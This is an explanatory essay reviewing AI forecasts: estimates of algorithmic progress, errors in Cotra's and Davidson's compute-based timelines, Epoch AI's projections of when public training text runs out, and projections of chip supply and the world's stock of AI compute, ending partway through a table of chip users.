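For language models, researchers mostly can't repeat the training, so they estimate progress from published results. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted an equation to 231 models, relating how well each one predicts text to its size, training data and date. The date term measures how much less compute a newer model needs for the same result. Compute requirements halved every 8 months (95 percent interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a gain of about 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x), which is the source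 of the common figure of 3x.

That already wide interval grew to between 1.5x and 64x a year after Epoch AI updated the data, according to its 2026 guide by Anson Ho, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Other methods have since given both higher and lower figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on one capability scale. Its main method gives 6x a year, and two alternatives give 10x and 20x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each capability level fell. A subjectively weighted average across levels gives 60x a year, but the median is 16x.

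Estimates of this second kind rest on a handful of models at each level and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found gains of only about 1.6x a year when model size and data stay the same. This estimate is narrower than the others because it excludes gains from better data and from a better balance between model size and data.

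Several estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of 6 to 8 months: Epoch AI's, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and the 3x in *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling price of running models at a given level of performance, uses only openly available models so that changes in competition matter less, and then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure is about predicting text, Amodei's is an executive's guess, and the third is about the cost of using models rather than training them.

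Ho's best guess is 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

### Better data and larger scale

If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, would be nearly a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two have fairly similar designs. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. But that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, so part of the measured progress comes from uncounted compute.

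The rest may come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design they replaced in language models. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives total gains of about 3,400-fold over roughly a decade, or 2.2x a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of that total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's gains could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give hardware over the same period.

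The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out post-training and takes its allowance for better data from other research. The basic finding is still a problem for the decomposition, which multiplies the factors as if they were independent. If a method works better at larger scale, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from growing compute. A forecaster who assumes that spending slows in 2028 but algorithms keep improving 3x a year may then be too optimistic.

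### How Cotra and Davidson did

Cotra's projection of physical compute was accurate. Her spreadsheet has the largest training run of 2025 costing $1 billion at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4×10²⁶ FLOP in total. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

Two of her errors roughly canceled out, because Grok 4 cost about half as much as she had assumed but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute. She assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, which almost exactly matches the trend across Epoch AI's 470 chips. She projected that spending would double only every two years after 2025, or 1.4x a year, far slower than training costs have grown so far.

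Alexander notes that Cotra and Davidson left out run length. This isn't really an error for Cotra, because her budget is for a whole run and already includes the cost of a longer one.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. She began with Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed halved every 16 months, and a colleague's reading of an older study by Grace, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three and a half years, or 1.2x to 1.4x a year, for two sensible reasons. Researchers could optimize directly for a benchmark like ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that nobody had built, and such a model might require progress on several separate problems. Later evidence favors about 3x a year, and even the bottom of the 1.8x to 5.3x range is above her fastest rate.

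Davidson made a similar error in his 2023 model, though he had better data. A set of slides on his framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, puts algorithmic progress over the previous decade at 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year, but adds that progress toward human-level AI "might be different". The default settings of his interactive model give only about 1.25x a year.

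Sources disagree about how fast Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow. Alexander gives 3.6x a year for both, while others give 2.5x for Davidson. The 2.5x comes from the interactive model's defaults, which assume that each year the world economy grows 3 percent, the share of it spent on computing grows 19 percent, and the share of that computing used for training grows 55 percent. Multiplied together, these give 1.9x a year. Software improvements of 1.25x a year raise the total to 2.4x, and slowly improving chips account for the rest. If chips improved at Cotra's rate instead, the total would be about 3.1x, so hardware accounts for much of the disagreement.

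Cotra's inputs imply a growth rate that falls after 2025. To get from GPT-3's estimated $4.6 million to $1 billion in 2025, spending had to grow 2.9x a year. With cheaper chips and better algorithms each adding a factor of about 1.3x a year, effective compute grows 5x a year until 2025 and about 2.4x a year after that. The average over the 2020s is 3.5x, close to Alexander's 3.6x. His comparison with the measured 10.7x is therefore reasonable for the decade as a whole, but it understates how slow her projected growth becomes after 2025.

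Investment and automated research speed everything up in the later part of Davidson's model, so neither 2.5x nor 3.6x applies there. Coefficient Giving summarizes his median result as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute in the three years between automating a fifth of cognitive work and automating all of it, which works out to more than 20x a year.

### What the error did to the date

One of Cotra's middle estimates puts the compute needed for a transformative model at 3×10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. If algorithms improve by a factor a each year, the largest run is big enough after t years, when:

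3×10³⁴ ÷ aᵗ = 4×10²⁶ × 1.87^(t − 5)

The right-hand side is Cotra's physical compute, which starts at 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and grows 1.87x a year. She also limited the total gain from algorithms to 1,000-fold for this estimate. In the table, the gains stop abruptly at that limit.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Date without a limit | Date with the 1,000-fold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | Slowest rate in Cotra's evidence | 2045 | 2045 |
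| 1.41x | Cotra's choice | 2042 | 2043 |
| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown | 2039 | 2043 |
| 1.9x | Fastest rate in Cotra's evidence | 2037 | 2043 |
| 3x | Language models | 2032 | 2043 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 2027 | 2043 |

If we replace her assumptions about algorithms with improvement of 3x a year without limit, the date moves from 2043 to 2032. Her published median was later, around 2050, because she also gave weight to much larger requirements. Ho likewise thinks that underestimating software progress may have made her forecast more than a decade too late.

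A sensitivity analysis usually changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. Judging by the last column, such a test would have missed the problem. With the limit in place, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.41x to 10x a year doesn't change the answer, so an analyst would have concluded that algorithms hardly mattered. To find the error, she would have had to vary the rate and the limit together. At 3x a year, algorithms would have reached the 1,000-fold limit by 2026.

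Without the limit, the rates Cotra started from gave dates from 2037 to 2045. That spread should have prompted more research on algorithms. It still wouldn't have included 2032, because all of those rates were slower than 3x a year.

Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them. But Alexander reports that she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who said in an early critique that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had also pointed out that she spent most of her time on the compute requirement, a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

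Corrected growth rates explain only part of the change in more recent forecasts. Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got full automation in 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a smaller training requirement, which Crox cut from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² effective FLOP. He made the cut because he judged that AI in 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, a judgment that is much harder to check than a growth rate.

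*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes a dispute about the method itself, over whether multiplying rough guesses works when the forecaster is uncertain about the world. Cotra thought it did, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought it didn't. Cotra's record partly supports both of them. Her errors on spending and prices canceled out, as people who make such estimates hope, but the model had no opposite error to offset the one on algorithms.

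## Projecting when training text runs out

Projections of training compute assume that developers will also have enough text to train on. The amount of text people have written is limited, and since 2022 Epoch AI has tried to estimate when a single training run would use all of it. Forecasters estimate the stock of usable public text, project how fast training sets will grow, and find the year when a training set would be as large as the stock. Like Cotra's model, the method multiplies several rough guesses.

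Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give the current projection in *Will we run out of data?* They estimate that the stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens and that training datasets will reach that size in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Two years earlier, Epoch AI had expected developers to run out of high-quality text in about 2024.

### Estimating the stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index because nobody has counted the pages on the web. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, and compared the number of results Google reported for each with how often the word appeared in a large sample of web text. For example, if a word appears on 1 percent of sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion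 to 1.2 trillion. They took the counts from Google's interface for programmers. The ordinary search page reports about half as many results for the same words, so using those counts would have roughly halved the estimate.

An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250×10⁹ pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 4.4×10¹⁴ tokens

The published median is a little higher, 510 trillion tokens, because the forecasters drew each input from a range instead of using a single value. The 95 percent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they estimated the total text internet users had uploaded and got 3,100 trillion tokens. That figure includes private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper bound on what developers could collect from the open web.

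Much of this text does little to improve a model. There is no standard measure of quality, and the forecasters consider one dataset better than another of similar size if it produces a better model. In one experiment they relied on, keeping only a tenth of the original web text gave the best results. They put the usable share at 10 to 40 percent.

The last adjustment is for repetition, since developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Each extra pass adds less than the one before, and reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5. Their summary gives a range of 2 to 5. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range comes close to their result:

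510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.16 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text. The rest is repetition, which is easy to forget when comparing the stock with the size of a real training set.

### Projecting demand

The simpler of the two demand projections extrapolates the historical growth rate. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4x a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9x to 3.0x. The largest sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so at this rate they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028.

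The other projection starts from compute. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the Chinchilla study, then a run of C FLOP needs this many tokens:

D = √(20/6 × C)

Because of the square root, a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text. The forecasters took C from the 2022 projection of the largest training run, whose median for 2030 is 4.7×10²⁸ FLOP. That gives about 400 trillion tokens, so by this method alone the crossing comes a year or two later than on the historical trend. They weighted the two projections equally, reasoning that the historical trend is simpler but can't continue once the growth in compute behind it ends.

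The forecast compares a stock of text that includes repeated training on the same text with dataset sizes that normally count each text once. A developer who trained four times on 75 trillion tokens would have used up the stock of 300 trillion, but the records would list a dataset of 75 trillion.

### Working out the crossing

At the usual six operations per parameter per token, and with one parameter for every 20 tokens, the compute that D tokens can support is:

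C = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 300 trillion tokens, this gives 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP, enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues give about 5×10²⁸ FLOP because their chart shows training datasets reaching the size of the stock at about 400 trillion tokens, and 0.3 × (4×10¹⁴)² is 4.8×10²⁸. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a third more tokens supports 1.8 times as much compute. Growth of the web between 2024 and 2028 may explain some of the extra text, and rounding may explain the rest. Epoch AI's summary quotes 300 trillion tokens alongside 5×10²⁸ FLOP, but that much compute corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens.

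The projected date is much less sensitive to the size of the text stock than the compute figure is. When training sets grow 2.4x a year, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years. The 90 percent interval for the stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, a stock at the low end would run out in late 2026 and one at the high end in 2029. The web's growth barely affects the date. The forecasters assumed 0 to 10 percent a year, having found that Google's index hadn't grown in a decade.

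### Small models trained on extra text

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget. But smaller models cost less to run, so a developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, which researchers call overtraining. Overtraining by 5x means using 100 tokens per parameter, so a given stock of text can support only a fifth as much training compute.

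| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Largest run that 300 trillion tokens support | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 5x | 100 | 5.4×10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 100x | 2,000 | 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

Epoch AI's dates are consistent with the trend in compute. Compute grows 4–5x a year, so it takes about a year to grow fivefold and about three years to grow a hundredfold. The projected date when training text runs out moves earlier by the same amounts.

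Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much overtraining is most profitable by modeling a developer who divides a fixed amount of compute between training and serving users. Demand in the model rises with quality and falls with price. The most profitable policy is close to the 20-to-1 ratio if customers are not very sensitive to either, but can reach 100x overtraining if they are very sensitive to both. The forecasters considered 5x reasonable for leading models.

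The 2025 date in the last row was realistic given the compute available. If xAI had put all of Grok 4's compute into pre-training at 2,000 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 410 trillion tokens, more than the entire stock. However, no developer has disclosed a dataset close to that size.

### Training beyond the crossing

Developers who reached the limit could still enlarge their models without adding text. Using a scaling law, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring the same gains as up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Those gains would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and progress would flatten after three to six years.

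More human text is hard to find in useful amounts. Adding closed platforms and messaging apps would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the date when text runs out by only a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies hold the data. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

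Running out of public text needn't stop progress if developers find a substitute. In 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10 percent. Villalobos and colleagues also expected developers to find other sources in time.

### How the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 forecast separated high-quality text, such as books, papers and selected web pages, from everything else. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected demand in the same two ways and got these dates:

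| Stock | From past dataset growth (90% interval) | From compute (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | Mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | Early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

Their summary said that developers would exhaust high-quality text "before 2026".

Epoch AI attributes the later date to two findings. The 2022 forecast assumed that high-quality data was about half web text and half curated sources, which limited the stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate 5x. The second finding, that developers can reuse text without much loss, raised it another 2–5x.

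Together, the two findings multiply the stock by 10 to 25, which accounts for most of the thirtyfold increase from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Some of the rest may come from including more languages. The 2022 summary describes its stock as English text, while the 2024 estimate covers all languages, and English makes up only about 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open datasets. At 2.4x a year, a thirtyfold increase in the stock delays the crossing by 3.9 years, close to the four years between 2024 and 2028.

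The 2022 forecast was accurate about demand: training sets passed 10 trillion tokens within months of the projected date. Databricks' DBRX, released in March 2024, reportedly used 12 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion the next month. But these developers hadn't run out of good text, because they were filtering it from a web many times larger.

The forecast was meant to find out when data would start to limit developers, and the hardest part was choosing which category of text to count. The category it used stopped mattering, so calling the forecast right about that category is too generous. As the table shows, switching from high-quality to low-quality text moved the date by 8 to 16 years, while the 90 percent intervals for high-quality text were only about two years wide. The intervals covered uncertainty about growth rates and the amount of text in each category, but not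 about whether developers needed to stay within the category.

The forecasters didn't expect a crisis in 2024. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the projection left out synthetic data and any major improvement in how efficiently models learn from text. When they polled their own team, the average estimate of the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 was about 20 percent. That estimate is their actual prediction, and it is too early to judge. The 2022 projection of the date failed because its estimate of the stock of text was far too low.

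### What developers have used since

Epoch AI's table of training sets runs to August 2025. The last column below uses the tokens and compute in the table to compare each model's ratio of tokens to parameters with the 20-to-1 rule.

| Model | Released | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 3.8×10²⁵ | 2x |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 3.4×10²⁴ | 20x |
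| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 5.2×10²⁵ | 5x |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8×10²⁴ | 81x |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 3.0×10²⁴ | 26x |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 4.4×10²⁴ | 36x |

Developers do overtrain, but the two models with the most compute were overtrained the least, which supports the forecasters' choice of 5x for frontier models. The ratios are rough for every model except Llama 3.1, because the others are mixture-of-experts models and the 20-to-1 rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

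The table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be half the stock. Epoch AI seems to have calculated this figure from an estimate of compute rather than taken it from an OpenAI disclosure. The table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model that OpenAI released the same day.

The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4x in a year, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 to 36 trillion for Qwen3. At that rate, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in September 2027, close to the projected date. Epoch AI now reports a faster trend of 3.7x a year for language datasets in general. Extrapolating from Llama 3 at that rate would give a date of August 2026. Like the 9.5x trend in language models' compute, the 3.7x trend may partly reflect how small the early models were.

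Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about an eighth of the 300 trillion but more than a third of the forecast's estimate of roughly 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens. Outsiders can't tell which comparison is fairer, because they rarely know what a dataset contains. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases whose developers had published at least the weights. Thirty-seven disclosed the size of the training data, but only three adequately described its mix of subjects. Meta named its sources and their proportions for the first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for later ones. A dataset of 36 trillion tokens could include repeated text or text written by other models, and its size wouldn't show either.

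### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The 2024 paper excluded synthetic data (text generated by AI models) from the stock. Such text is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than Qwen3's whole training set.

The value of synthetic text was much less certain. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained one of Meta's models on synthetic text, and a passage about church architecture eventually turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Researchers call this model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and in subjects such as mathematics and programming, developers can check the output and discard errors. Sam Altman, whose company was already experimenting with synthetic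 data, said it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model turned out to be generating a quadrillion tokens of it.

By 2026 synthetic data had become a normal part of pre-training. In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) taught it to engineering students at Berkeley as a way past the "data wall", though he works on synthetic data at Nvidia and has a professional interest in its success. Researchers have also been revising the scaling laws. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that the classical laws assume an unlimited supply of fresh text, and proposes a law that also covers cases where data is the limit rather than compute. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) addresses the same problem for model-generated text.

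Some of this research suggests that the stock of usable text may not be fixed. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which the benefit of filtering depended on the total compute budget. If that holds for the largest models, the usable share of the web isn't a constant 10 to 40 percent, because a developer with more compute may do better with new, lower-quality text than with another pass over the best text. The paper also cites evidence that developers can have a model rephrase web pages instead of training on the same text again. The 2024 forecast has no category for rephrased pages, which are partly human and partly synthetic.

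Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, requires good problems and reliable ways to check the answers rather than trillions of new words. Reasoning training reduces the pre-training compute needed by a factor of about ten. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that cuts the text needed by a factor of about three, which would delay the date when text runs out by some 16 months.

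Text may still have been a constraint. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI would have advanced faster in 2025 with more good web text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened with more text. If it is correct, the shortage began to matter well before the 2028 crossing, without visibly slowing overall progress.

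Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning whether it shows the skills a model lacks. Epoch AI's forecast is mostly about quantity, while recent spending seems to be aimed at quality and coverage. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. 钛媒体's July 2026 article *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies have also been buying used books, in orders of 1,000 to a million. A sample of books in the 2024 paper averaged about 140,000 tokens each, so a million books hold roughly 140 billion tokens. That is 0.4 percent of Qwen3's training set, probably too little for quantity to be the reason for buying them.

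People are writing less on some websites as they turn to AI. Programmers posted more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow before ChatGPT came out and fewer than 50,000 two years later, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The decline hardly changes the total stock of text, but it leaves models with fewer human answers about new software to train on.

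The 2024 forecast is therefore still unresolved. December 2026 is within its 80 percent interval, and the largest known training run is 50 to 100 times smaller than the one that would use up the stock. Developers may never use it up if they keep putting their extra compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic text. In that case the forecast would be wrong for much the same reason as the 2022 one, because developers found useful data outside the category the forecasters had measured.

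### How the press reported it

News coverage mostly left out the assumptions. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported that AI could exhaust high-quality text "as soon as 2026". In the 2022 forecast, 2024 was the central date and 2026 the latest likely one, so the article presented the end of the range as its start. This made the forecast sound less urgent than it was and made it harder to notice when the date had passed.

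In April 2024 Stanford's AI Index repeated the original projection, and news outlets warned that the largest models could run out of text by the end of the year. Epoch AI was already revising the projection. Epoch's Jaime Sevilla told the journalist Katyanna Quach that there was enough public text for another five or six years, because lower-quality text had turned out to be more useful than expected.

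The revision came out that June, and the press covered it in a similar way. The Associated Press headline for O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, gave the date as "as early as 2026", the bottom of the new interval, rather than the median of 2028. Fortune (2024) ran the story with a warning that a bottleneck could soon hurt OpenAI. O'Brien's article did explain that the previous forecast had been more pessimistic and why it had changed. It also quoted Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, who doubted that developers needed ever larger models.

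The old date still appeared in print after the forecast was revised. Data Stewards reports that a later AI Index switched to the 2026–2032 range, under the label "peak data". But in August 2026 爱范儿 gave that range and added that high-quality text might run out as early as 2026, two years before public text as a whole. The article combined a date from the 2022 forecast with one from the paper that replaced it.

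## Projecting chip supply and the world's stock of compute

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: text, electricity, chips, and latency, the unavoidable delay before chips can finish one step and start the next. It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow and then used the smallest of these estimates.

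| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Together, the limits allow a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The largest models in 2024 used 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of 4x annual growth would also bring that to about 2×10²⁹. Growth could therefore continue at this rate until 2030, but it would by then be close to the limit.

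For each input, the forecasters chose a low, a middle and a high value, and simulated many combinations. They made some inputs move together. Fast growth in chip production usually came with fast growth in power capacity, because the same investment boom would pay for both. When the tightest of several limits sets the estimate, letting the inputs vary independently would lower it, because at least one limit would be unusually tight more often.

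The study estimates what would be technically possible. The cluster for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for it. If the largest run of 2030 is much smaller because investors lost interest, the study won't have been wrong.

### From wafers to a training run

Chipmakers print processors on silicon discs called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data fast enough for AI. Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit production more than wafers. The two million H100 processors expected in 2024 needed only about 5 percent of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometer process.

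TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 by the end of 2024. Memory makers had almost sold out their production until 2026. From such plans, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30 to 100 percent annually. It also assumed that new chips would get 44 percent faster each year. Together, these rates mean that the total computing power of each year's new chips would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year.

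To check that there would be enough wafers, the forecasters estimated that factories would make 10 to 37 million of the most advanced kind by 2030, and that about a fifth would go to AI chips. The world's AI chips could then perform between 2×10³⁰ and 4×10³¹ FLOP a year, with a midpoint of about 9×10³⁰.

One developer would get only part of this. Google had the most AI chips at the start of 2024, about a third of the total. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company could use 80 percent of its chips for training. The reasoning was that a company serves users with about as much compute as it used for training the year before. If training compute grows 4x a year, the split between training and serving is then four to one. A third of the world's chips times 80 percent is 26 percent. Runs would last two to nine months, with a midpoint of about 0.35 years:

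9×10³⁰ FLOP per year × 0.26 × 0.35 years ≈ 8×10²⁹ FLOP

The published median limit is a run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP, which would take about 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. Epoch AI also considered an extreme case: if TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips, the limit would rise about tenfold. Apple's purchase of around 90 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer production in 2023 is a partial precedent.

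### The latency limit

Adding chips can't shorten every part of a training run. The software processes text in batches and adjusts the model after each one, so the batches must run one after another. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Each layer takes at least about 120 microseconds (millionths of a second) on a standard eight-chip server, because every multiplication has a start-up delay and the chips have to exchange results.

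Developers can make batches larger, but beyond a certain size, the extra text hardly improves each adjustment. Epoch AI assumed 60 million tokens per batch, a figure rumored for GPT-4. Its estimate for a nine-month run implies a model with about 850 layers:

850 layers × 120 microseconds ≈ 0.1 seconds per batch

24 million seconds ÷ 0.1 × 60 million tokens ≈ 1.4×10¹⁶ tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 6×10³¹ FLOP training run of a model with 700 trillion parameters. But a cluster this large would have so many servers that the delays between them would raise the time per layer to about 400 microseconds, lowering the limit to 7×10³⁰ FLOP. The limit would rise about tenfold if larger models can use larger batches, which the forecasters thought likely but called speculative.

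Even the bottom of the final range is 15 times the study's overall result, so latency is a problem for the 2030s at the earliest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data also reports that Nvidia now sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks that connect 72 of them, a kind of hardware improvement that Epoch AI suggested would help.

### From possible to likely

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, went further and forecast that growth of 4–5x a year would probably continue. It also covered funding, which the 2024 study had left out. The cluster for the largest run would cost about $200 billion. AI developers' revenue had been growing about 3x a year, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Companies had already planned clusters large enough to stay on trend until 2028.

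The report projects a largest run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the 2024 figure, and says this will be 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. These statements are inconsistent if the comparison is with Grok 4, since 10²⁹ FLOP is 200 times its total. Growth of 4–5x a year from Grok 4 would give 3×10²⁹ to 7×10²⁹ FLOP by January 2030. The projection is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

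In 2024 Epoch AI expected training runs to become about three times as long by 2030. By 2025 it had changed its view, because frontier runs had reportedly settled at around two months. Nearly all further growth in training compute would therefore have to come from more and better chips.

That made the size of the world's stock more important. The report projects that installed computing power will grow 2.3x a year while the largest training run grows 4–5x a year. Both are possible for a while because a frontier run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. The 2024 study had assumed that a run could use 26 percent.

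### Counting the world's chips

Chipmakers rarely say how many AI chips they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number mainly from their financial reports. For Nvidia, it splits the company's quarterly revenue from computing products among chip models, using remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

The result can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI had estimated the revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at Huang's price. Its final model gives 4.3 million, but Epoch AI raised its price estimates partly to fit Huang's statement, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be. For the newer Blackwell chips, the model gives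 2.54 million, about 15 percent below Huang's figure of 3 million, which is a small error by the standards of this field.

Epoch AI uses different evidence for other chips. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on them from Broadcom's revenue and divides it by a price per chip, calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2 it relies mostly on a number the company disclosed, and for Huawei's chips on outside analysts.

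Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds these chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each performs per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most of the 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two. They are narrowest for Nvidia, where the evidence is best, and the figures for Amazon are the least certain. The database leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Retirement matters little so far because the stock has grown so fast that most of it is new.

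By this method, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. This delay hardly affects the growth rate, but it greatly affects any estimate of a company's share.

### Owners and users

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Based on customs records, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

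The owners aren't always the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose advertisements and posts or, in Google's case, rent them out. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
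| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
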